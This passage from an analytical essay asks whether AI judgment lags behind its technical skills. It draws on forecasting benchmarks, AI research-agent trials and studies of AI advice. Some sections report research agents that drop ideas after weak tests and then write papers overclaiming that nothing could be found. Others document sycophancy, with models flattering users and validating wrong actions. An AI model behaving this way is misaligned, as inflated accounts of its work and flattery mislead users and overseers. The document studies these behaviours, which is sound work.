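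These cases are too few to reveal a pattern, and the way people choose examples biases the sample. A wrong letter count spreads because it is funny and anyone can verify it in seconds. Mediocre advice about a merger is less likely to spread, since it isn't funny and people may never find out that it was mediocre. Famous weak spots are therefore disproportionately ones that people can check, and developers can train on those. How quickly these weak spots closed is a good reason to doubt that jaggedness in general is permanent, but a poor basis for predicting how quickly models will improve at judgment. *The Shape of AI*, Mollick's late-2025 essay on One Useful Thing, fits this explanation, since hard mathematics had recently moved inside the frontier while running a vending machine was still outside it.

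### Turning a table of scores into one number

A more systematic argument from sceptics is that judgment may be part of a single general ability, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in human test scores in 1904 and proposed that a single general intelligence explained it. The AI equivalent is a general capability factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in model scores.

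Suppose four models take three tests, each marked out of 100.

| Invented model | Coding | Mathematics | Judgment | General factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | −2.20 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 14 | −0.38 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 12 | 0.08 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 20 | 2.50 |

The last column comes from principal component analysis. An analyst first puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Model D's scores become 1.34, 1.40 and 1.60. The analyst then looks for the weighted sum of the three tests that varies most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here the best weights are about 0.58, 0.59 and 0.56, so D's factor score is

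0.58 × 1.34 + 0.59 × 1.40 + 0.56 × 1.60 ≈ 2.50

The factor scores have a variance of 2.82. Each of the three rescaled tests has a variance of 1, for a total of 3, so the general factor accounts for 2.82 / 3, or 94%, of the variation.

In real scores the factor is large but less dominant. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component accounts for about half of the variance. The weights it lists are all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.30 for a set of hard science questions to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. Many models had not been run on many of the tests, so the analyst estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models. That probably makes the scores look a little more uniform than they are.

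The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. Its largest positive weights are on tests of office work and computer use, and its largest negative weights are on video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as Claude's. Three versions of Claude Sonnet scored highest on the component and GPT-5 scored lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component therefore seems to reflect one company's priorities more than wisdom.

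### Why one factor doesn't rule out a lag

In the invented table, the factor explains 94% of the variation, and judgment has nearly the same weight as coding. But judgment rises only from 10 to 20, while coding rises from 20 to 80. If a skill becomes useful at a score of 50, coding and mathematics both become useful with model C, but judgment does not become useful with any of the models.

The analysis misses a lag in judgment that all models share because it first standardizes the scores on each test. Subtracting the test's average discards how good the models are at it, and dividing by the standard deviation discards how quickly they improve. What remains is mostly the order of the models. If every model were late at judgment in the same way, that order would be the same on every test and the general factor would be just as strong. A single factor is therefore evidence against judgment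 being a separate skill that some models have and others of equal general ability lack, but not against judgment being weaker, improving more slowly or appearing later than technical skills.

A related method keeps some of the missing information. Epoch AI combines benchmarks into a Capabilities Index using the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is then roughly

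1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores one half. Suppose a coding test has a difficulty of 140, a judgment test has 158, and models gain 12 points a year. Models will reach one half on the judgment test 18 months after the coding test:

(158 − 140) / 12 = 1.5 years

In this kind of index, a lag in judgment appears as a harder benchmark. A judgment test may also be harder simply because it contains harder questions, just as some coding tests are harder than others. Researchers need to know how people do on both judgment and technical tests to distinguish these explanations, which is why Morris and colleagues measure models against a human baseline.

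The index also can't establish that one skill is growing faster than another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same amount of cleverness as the step from 85 to 100. The same caution applies to a finding in METR's November report on Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models on its own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That change comes from the skills the benchmarks measure, and judgment could still be improving no faster than it used to.

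High correlations between benchmarks are also weaker evidence of a single underlying skill than they seem. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two come from different categories. But some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and those models will rank in the same order on almost any two skills that improve over time. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age. A better test would compare models released within a few months of each other.

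Finally, an analysis can only find skills that the tests measure. The benchmarks with the heaviest weights in Epoch AI's general factor are mostly about science, coding and mathematics. The benchmark that comes closest to testing strategy is Balrog, a set of computer games that reward planning. Its weight of 0.27 is about average, which mildly supports the sceptics. But a game about building factories has a large weight on the second component, so planning may not be a single skill either.

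A reanalysis from the summer of 2026 added human scores to the table and fitted four skills instead of one. The leading AI models scored higher than every group of humans on scientific knowledge, but lower than human experts on abstract puzzles. None of the four skills was judgment, but the analysis had little chance of detecting a separate skill of judgment because 94% of the table was empty and it included few tests of judgment.

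### Does strategy follow general capability?

Several people who replied to Dai's 2026 post on strategic competence made the sceptics' argument without any statistics. One expects strategic competence to largely track general capability. Another thinks developers are already improving models in that direction, so it will improve regardless. A third sees no reason why AIs wouldn't easily surpass the level Dai has in mind.

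They may be right about strategy, since it builds on planning skills that developers already train. But "tracks" can mean that strategy improves whenever general capability does, and the judgment column in the invented table also improves that way but remains poor. The first commenter also made an exception for advisers whose reasoning different people and AI systems can all trust, saying these would need deliberate work on auditing and institutions.

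Epoch AI's analyst describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so developers who raise it improve their models across the board. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The analyst takes Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, where judgment would improve only if somebody paid for it. Dai expects companies to neglect grand strategy, so in that world strategy would probably lag. In the deep world it would improve as the underlying ability rose, though it might still arrive late.

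One way to tell the worlds apart is to give models an unusual test they haven't trained for and see whether the general factor predicts their scores. For judgment, it would be better to give several such tests to models of similar age and general ability. If the same models did well on all of them, and the general factor couldn't explain why, judgment would look like a separate skill. Epoch AI's analyst points out that outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual. The analyst also notes that tests the best models fail attract more attention than tests they pass, which makes AI look more uneven than it is.

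## Where judgment can be scored, how large is the gap?

Few benchmarks test judgment, but forecasting and AI research both produce results that people can score. AI research is especially useful because a single project requires both engineering and decisions about what to investigate, so people can compare an agent's technical skill with its judgment.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of a ceasefire by June, the score is

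ceasefire: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

no ceasefire: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Overstating confidence makes the average score worse. If the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% will average 0.16, while one who says 100% will average 0.20.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Software generates its dataset questions from data such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. Its market questions come from prediction sites and are often about one-off events. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so a model can't have memorised them.

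The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that models had overtaken the public, with the median public forecast falling from second place to 22nd within a year. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, still behind the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combined several models with a search for recent news and was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

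"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the other leading systems the figure was about 15%, which makes a real difference more plausible. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison also depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the newer questions.

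Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes claims of parity. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that, as of April 2026, superforecasters scored about 0.039 on market questions and the best AI scored 0.059. It also noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March, but only one still did in April. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, and its figures predate the July results, but the drop from four models to one is a good reason to wait for more questions to resolve.

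ForecastBench gives both human and AI forecasters the current market price for each market question, so they could simply repeat it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of 11 August. Among those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their parity on market questions may therefore mostly reflect knowing when to leave a good estimate alone, which is a small part of good judgment.

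### Tournaments against people

The forecasting site Metaculus gives professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions at the same time, which avoids comparing the AI systems with old human forecasts. In its tournament for the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots scored 20.03 points below a team of professionals. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins.

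Individual bots still looked weaker. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and the top bot scored 4.51 points below the professional team. Combining several bots' forecasts cancels some of their errors, so a government that consults one model might get worse forecasts than the bot team's result suggests.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The cup had hundreds of entrants, but they weren't necessarily the world's best human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that the cup has only about fifty questions a season, so luck probably has a large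 effect on who wins.

Forecasting companies make bolder claims. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that a co-founder of Preseen used AI to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Another company, FutureSearch, reported a gain of 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio. These profits would be impressive evidence if every company published all its bets, but people advertise the accounts that did well. A bot can also make money by reading the news a minute before everyone else, which takes speed more than judgment.

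### What a good forecast leaves out

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues that AI's judgment is still generally worse than people's, but that AI forecasting has improved because judgment matters less than the author used to think. People often rely on judgment because they don't have time to look everything up, while a model can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. Preseen's agent can also read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

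If this is right, forecasters with equal scores may not have equally good judgment. That wouldn't matter to someone who only wants an accurate probability, but it would matter a great deal in an unprecedented crisis, where there is less to look up. The results fit this explanation fairly well. AI matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, before it matched them on market questions, which depend less on looking things up. In the spring tournament, the bots beat the professionals on questions with numerical answers and lost on the others, though Metaculus warns that these samples are too small to trust.

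Most of the scored questions also resolve within months. The cup covers four months, while a treaty might last decades. A forecaster at the company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge over periods of years. Competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this.

Decision-makers usually need conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under each option. Knowing only that the chance of a war is 6% doesn't help a government decide whether to sign a treaty. It needs to know, for example, that the chance is 4% if it signs and 9% if it doesn't. Even those numbers could mislead if governments mostly sign treaties when relations are already improving, because the treaty would get credit for the improvement. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an earlier test in which AI did significantly worse on conditional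 questions than on ordinary ones. The experts its author consulted believed that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but nobody had recent measurements.

In these tournaments the organisers choose the questions, so a forecaster loses no points for failing to notice that a different question was more important. Mantic's co-founder told Hürriyet Daily News that the most advanced models can now formulate their own questions. This is a company's description of its own field, and producing many questions is much easier than recognising the one that should change a plan. Finally, even a perfect forecast doesn't determine what to do. Two mayors who both accept a 10% chance of flooding may disagree about whether to evacuate because one worries more about a false alarm.

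### Engineering and judgment in the same job

AI research is a test of some of these missing skills, because a researcher has to decide which idea is worth a week of work, notice when it has failed, and know what evidence would settle the question.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its usual data. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then marked the results as conference reviewers would.

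The agents did the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix one software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They considered the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agent working on tables discarded six approaches in 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that its failures showed there was nothing to find, an inference one reviewer called "a huge leap".

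AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the same faults. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again. Both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on the same question about tables using different software. It made many of the same mistakes, but used up its budget in just over two days.

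This is good evidence of a difference between engineering and judgment, but it comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the test's designers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, a bias they disclosed. The designers also disagreed about whether the agents' failures came from poor judgment, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get locked into early conclusions. No human had to answer the same questions in six days, and the original authors had worked for months, so the scores don't measure how far the agents fell short of what a good researcher could do in a week.

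Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) compares Claude with people more directly, using a test with a fixed goal. Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small model. Its average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But the report also says that "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to choose goals.

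To test judgment, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. Several models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether each proposal was better than the researcher's choice. The best model's proposals were judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals were judged better only about 20% of the time.

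The two figures can be combined. Let w be the share of all moments at which the researcher chooses badly. For the April model to win half the time overall,

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.50

which gives w ≈ 0.68. Researchers would have to go wrong about two-thirds of the time before the model's choices were better than theirs more often than not. If they go wrong a quarter of the time, the model wins 31% of comparisons. Nobody tried the model's proposals, either, so the judge had to guess where they would have led.

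### How much of the research does AI lead?

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which rates Claude's role in the company's research and development from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at level 4, where Claude "leads", rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at or above level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

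This growth is very fast, but it is weak evidence about the choice of questions. At level 4, a person still provides the prompt and supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the AI would identify the problem itself only at level 5, which none of the work Anthropic measured had reached. Anthropic based its ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate work AI produced carries risk. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post about its automated research intern, that people still set its research priorities.

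Anthropic suggests that a lack of research taste may not hold AI back much. Most progress in AI comes from trying something, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is already good at that. AI might also acquire research taste in time, as it has other abilities it once lacked.

### When agents had better ideas than people

One experiment seems to contradict the idea that AI lacks research judgment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to retrain small models to correct ten known faults, such as lying and flattering users. They also gave 28 researchers with AI safety experience up to eight hours each to suggest ideas for seven of those faults. For all seven, the agents' best method removed more of the problem than the best human idea did, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass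 it.

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The agents did about as well in both sets.

But the people couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents could improve theirs for up to 48 hours. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and the random error in measuring each one had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The best methods did work on a benchmark that the agents never saw, so luck can't explain the whole improvement, but it may explain some of the lead over people.

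These agents used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that produced the two rejected papers. The difference was that people had already turned each fault into a set of scores, so an agent could try a method, learn within an hour or so whether it worked, and try another. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to faults that researchers can measure this way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how research on vaguer questions might look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI notice.

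The two experiments are compatible because Opus 4.8 could find good methods when someone had defined success, but did badly when it had to decide what would count as a good answer. This is evidence of a lag in that part of research judgment, not in every kind of creative or scientific choice.

### Turning parity dates into months

The arrival lag is the time between AI reaching human parity in a technical skill and reaching it in a form of judgment.

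Anthropic's speed test provides a technical date. If Claude's speed-up grew by a constant percentage each month between May 2025 and April 2026, the time it took to rise from 3 times to the human level of 4 times was

11 × ln(4/3) / ln(52/3) ≈ 1.1 months

so parity came in about June 2025. Dates for judgment vary much more. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), in *Metaculus Launches FutureEval to Track AI Forecasting Accuracy*, projected that AI would overtake the site's ordinary community by April 2026 and its professionals by mid-2027.

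| Test of judgment | Human comparison | Parity | Lag after June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next research step | Researchers when they chose badly | By November 2025 | At most 5 months |
| Next research step | Researchers when they chose well | Not by April 2026 | More than 10 months |
| Metaculus questions | Ordinary community | April 2026, projected | 10 months |
| ForecastBench | Superforecasters | July 2026, likely | 13 months |
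| Metaculus questions | Professionals | Mid-2027, projected | About 24 months |

The two Metaculus projections are about the same benchmark, but the lag is about 14 months longer when AI is compared with professional forecasters instead of ordinary ones. The projections were also for AI models in general, while the specialised bots in the spring 2026 tournament were already close to the professionals as a team. If that counts as parity, the lag behind professionals falls from 24 months to about 10.

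Projected dates are also uncertain in themselves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the best model in October 2025 was 0.017 Brier points behind the superforecasters. Models had been improving by about 0.016 points a year, so the remaining gap was worth

0.017 / 0.016 ≈ 1.06 years

or 13 months, which puts parity in November 2026. The 95% confidence interval ran from January 2026 to November 2027. The same report projected parity for dataset questions in June and for market questions in August, both earlier than for the two combined, which is a sign of how rough these straight lines are. Likely parity came in July, four months ahead of the overall projection, though with the help of specialised systems.

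The lag also depends on which technical milestone it is measured from. Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by June 2026. If the lag is measured from parity in code quality, it shrinks from 13 months to one for superforecasters. For ordinary Metaculus forecasters, parity in judgment came two months earlier than parity in code quality.

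Anthropic still reports a large gap in choosing research goals, so the lag behind its speed test has no end date yet. By June 2026, the lag was already at least a year and still growing.

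## How does advice from language models compare with advice from human experts?

Forecasting tournaments and research trials score what an AI produces by itself. Advice is harder to score because the result also depends on what people ask, what they mention and what they do with the reply. Researchers have measured advice by how highly people rate it, whether it is correct, and whether the people who receive it end up better off. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a claim that AI gives better advice than experts means little unless we know which measure it refers to.

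### Good marks for imprudent advice

Suppose Lena wants to leave her office job and start a catering business. She takes home £3,000 a month, spends £2,000 and has saved £18,000. She tells a language model she has decided to quit, and asks how long her savings will last and how to resign on good terms. The model divides 18,000 by 2,000 and answers nine months. It drafts a polite resignation letter, lists the hygiene rules she must follow and praises her courage. Lena rates the reply nine out of ten, and an accountant who checks it finds no mistakes.

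The advice is still imprudent. The model didn't ask whether anyone has ever paid Lena to cook, or whether her employer would let her work three days a week. On three-fifths of her pay she would take home about £1,800 and fall short by only £200 a month. Leaving aside what the business earns or costs, her savings would then last

18,000 / 200 = 90 months

instead of nine. Part-time work may not be the right choice, since the business would grow more slowly and some businesses need a full-time owner. But a prudent adviser would have raised it before drafting the letter.

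Lena's rating doesn't reflect the problem because she doesn't know what the model left out, and the accountant doesn't notice it because everything in the reply is true. Her later outcome isn't conclusive either, because she might just be lucky. To find out whether the advice helps, researchers would need many people like her and would have to choose at random who received it.

### How people rate the advice

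The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, compared his replies with GPT-4's by asking members of the public, business students and an ethics panel how useful they found each one. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes an autumn 2023 pilot that used 20 of the column's dilemmas. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example so that raters wouldn't simply choose between prose styles. Earlier studies had found that models could give high-quality ethical advice from a single prompt, and the pilot extended this finding to raters with experience of ethical decisions.

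That is a good result for a model from 2023, but the raters judged how useful the advice seemed and didn't have to live with it. A newspaper column also starts with a dilemma that someone has already described clearly, which is a large part of the work of advising.

Writing style can strongly affect these comparisons. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate explanations of why certain acts were wrong or acceptable, without telling them which came from GPT-4 and which from people. The participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to GPT-4's writing style and notes that the human explanations came from university undergraduates. It is much less of an achievement to write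 more impressively than undergraduates than to reason better than an ethicist.

People don't have to trust a model for its advice to influence them. Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than models but found both equally persuasive in everyday moral dilemmas. When the researchers varied the quality of the justifications, people seldom adopted badly justified advice. This offers limited protection against imprudent advice, because a fluent model can give good-sounding reasons for almost anything.

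### Whether the advice is correct

Some tests of social judgment have an answer key. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) evaluated six models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek V3, on five standard emotional intelligence tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) also found that models can do better than people, in this case at judging how best to respond to a described social situation.

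These scores are evidence that models have social knowledge, but weaker evidence about how their advice compares with that of experts, because Schlegel and colleagues took their human average from the studies that first validated the tests, not from counsellors or mediators. The tests also supply the facts, whereas a counsellor has to discover them, and may need an hour to learn that a couple's arguments about money are really about a mother-in-law.

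The best evidence comparing models with professionals comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which evaluators judged clinical documents written by models to be as good as doctors' or better. In another study it cites, doctors with a model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Radiologists reading chest X-rays showed a similar pattern.

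Outside medicine, there is less evidence, and it is less favorable to models. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues note in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) that studies have often found models' medical and legal advice inaccurate or unfair. The Boston Consulting Group experiment doesn't settle how models compare with experts in management, because its researchers chose a task that GPT-4 got wrong.

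### When members of the public ask

Bean and colleagues tested whether people who need a model's medical knowledge can get it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK worked through one or two scenarios as if they had the symptoms at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

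The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without a person in between.

| Model | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition named, in conversation | Right action chosen, model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. At those odds, if a third of the people using models named one, nearly half of the control group did.

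The models alone averaged 94.9% on conditions, but named a relevant one in only about 69% of conversations. The loss therefore happened in two places:

before the model's suggestion: 94.9 − 68.6 = 26.3 points

after the model's suggestion: 68.6 − 34.5 = 34.1 points

Much of the loss before the models suggested conditions came from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only some of the important facts. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The loss after the suggestions came from people choosing badly among them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right, while 38.7% of the conditions on people's final lists were right. People could have done nearly as well by picking from the suggestions at random.

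The models made serious mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The models were partly to blame for the rest. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. The good adviser in Ana's case asked about her father's fall before recommending anything, and the same skill would have helped here. A model that has the medical facts but relies on a frightened person to volunteer the right symptom lacks an important part of practical judgment.

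The models alone also seem much better at identifying conditions (94.9%) than at deciding what to do (56.3%). Part of this apparent gap between knowledge and judgment comes from the marking, because a model got credit for naming any one condition from four doctors' combined list, while its action had to match a single answer out of five.

Exam scores did little to predict these problems. On some topics, a model scored above 80% on exam questions while people using it scored below 20% on the scenarios. Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with another language model playing the patient. This simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but how well it did on a scenario didn't predict how well real people would do. Training advisers on simulated clients may therefore not make them better at advising real people.

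People with the right training can get much more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a 2026 trial with 68 medical students. Those with a language model identified the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model made the correct diagnosis and none of the others did. The students probably knew which details to give the model and could tell a plausible suggestion from a poor one.

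### What happens to people who take the advice

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Kenya that measured advice by how much money business owners made. The trial ran from May to November 2023 with 640 owners of small businesses such as food stalls, farms and car washes, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Half could consult a GPT-4 adviser over WhatsApp, and 80% of all the owners had never used generative AI. The control group received a standard business guide, according to ICTworks (2024).

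In the published version, the adviser had no statistically significant average effect on revenues and profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained just over 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out.

An adviser might suggest that a car wash owner lower her prices, advertise more and offer seat cleaning. An owner who knows her prices are already too low will ignore the first suggestion, but one who doesn't know may follow it and lose money on every car. The suggestions are sensible, but they help only an owner who already has good judgment. Results for subgroups are less reliable than results for a whole trial, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but people had the same difficulty with the list of medical conditions.

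Luettgau and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 adults in the UK to study personal advice. Most participants talked to GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

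The advice had no lasting benefit for participants' well-being. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was just as true of hobby advice. This may be because people whose lives were already improving had more energy to act on a suggestion.

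The trial provides little evidence on whether a human adviser would have done better, because everyone talked to a model. Two or three weeks is also too short to judge a change of career. More worrying for someone like Lena, people followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, about as often as trivial advice. They seem not to have held the adviser to a higher standard when a mistake would do more harm. The advice was mostly safe, though. The researchers screened every message and reported that only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen a potentially harmful one without this screening.

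### Sycophancy

Lena's imaginary adviser treated her plan to quit as settled and complimented her on it. The most familiar form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for advice, defines a broader form called social sycophancy, in which a model is too protective of a user's "face", the self-image they want others to see. A model can flatter users even while contradicting them, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong that they did what was right for them. On average, the models tested offered emotional validation in 76% of their replies to requests for advice.

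Training is one cause of sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* also found that the human preference datasets developers use to train models implicitly reward sycophantic replies.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common social sycophancy is and how it affects people. The version published in Science (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added another experiment. Across 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 family, AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where the community had answered yes. The models sided with the user 51% of the time.

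The Decoder describes one such post, by someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

In the experiments, some participants got a sycophantic reply about a conflict and others got a non-sycophantic one. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

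| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own past conflict, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, where 10% amounts to about half a point on the scale. Participants reported what they intended to do, but nobody recorded who later apologised. Most people agreed that the user was wrong in the imagined conflicts, so it was a mistake for participants to feel more in the right. Nobody knows who was wrong in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

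The comparison group also matters. In the imagined conflicts, the comparison reply was candid and agreed with the consensus that the user was wrong. It may have made people more willing to apologise than they would otherwise have been, which would explain some of the difference. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared sycophantic AI with a neutral AI that presented several perspectives. In a study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

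Their longer trial did find a drawback to sycophantic AI. For three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. The sycophantic AI group rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral AI group, though both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The researchers think the sycophantic AI made people feel nearly as well understood as their friends and family did, so human company seemed less special. The difference is small, but many people use these systems for far longer than three weeks.

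### Does flattery make decisions worse?

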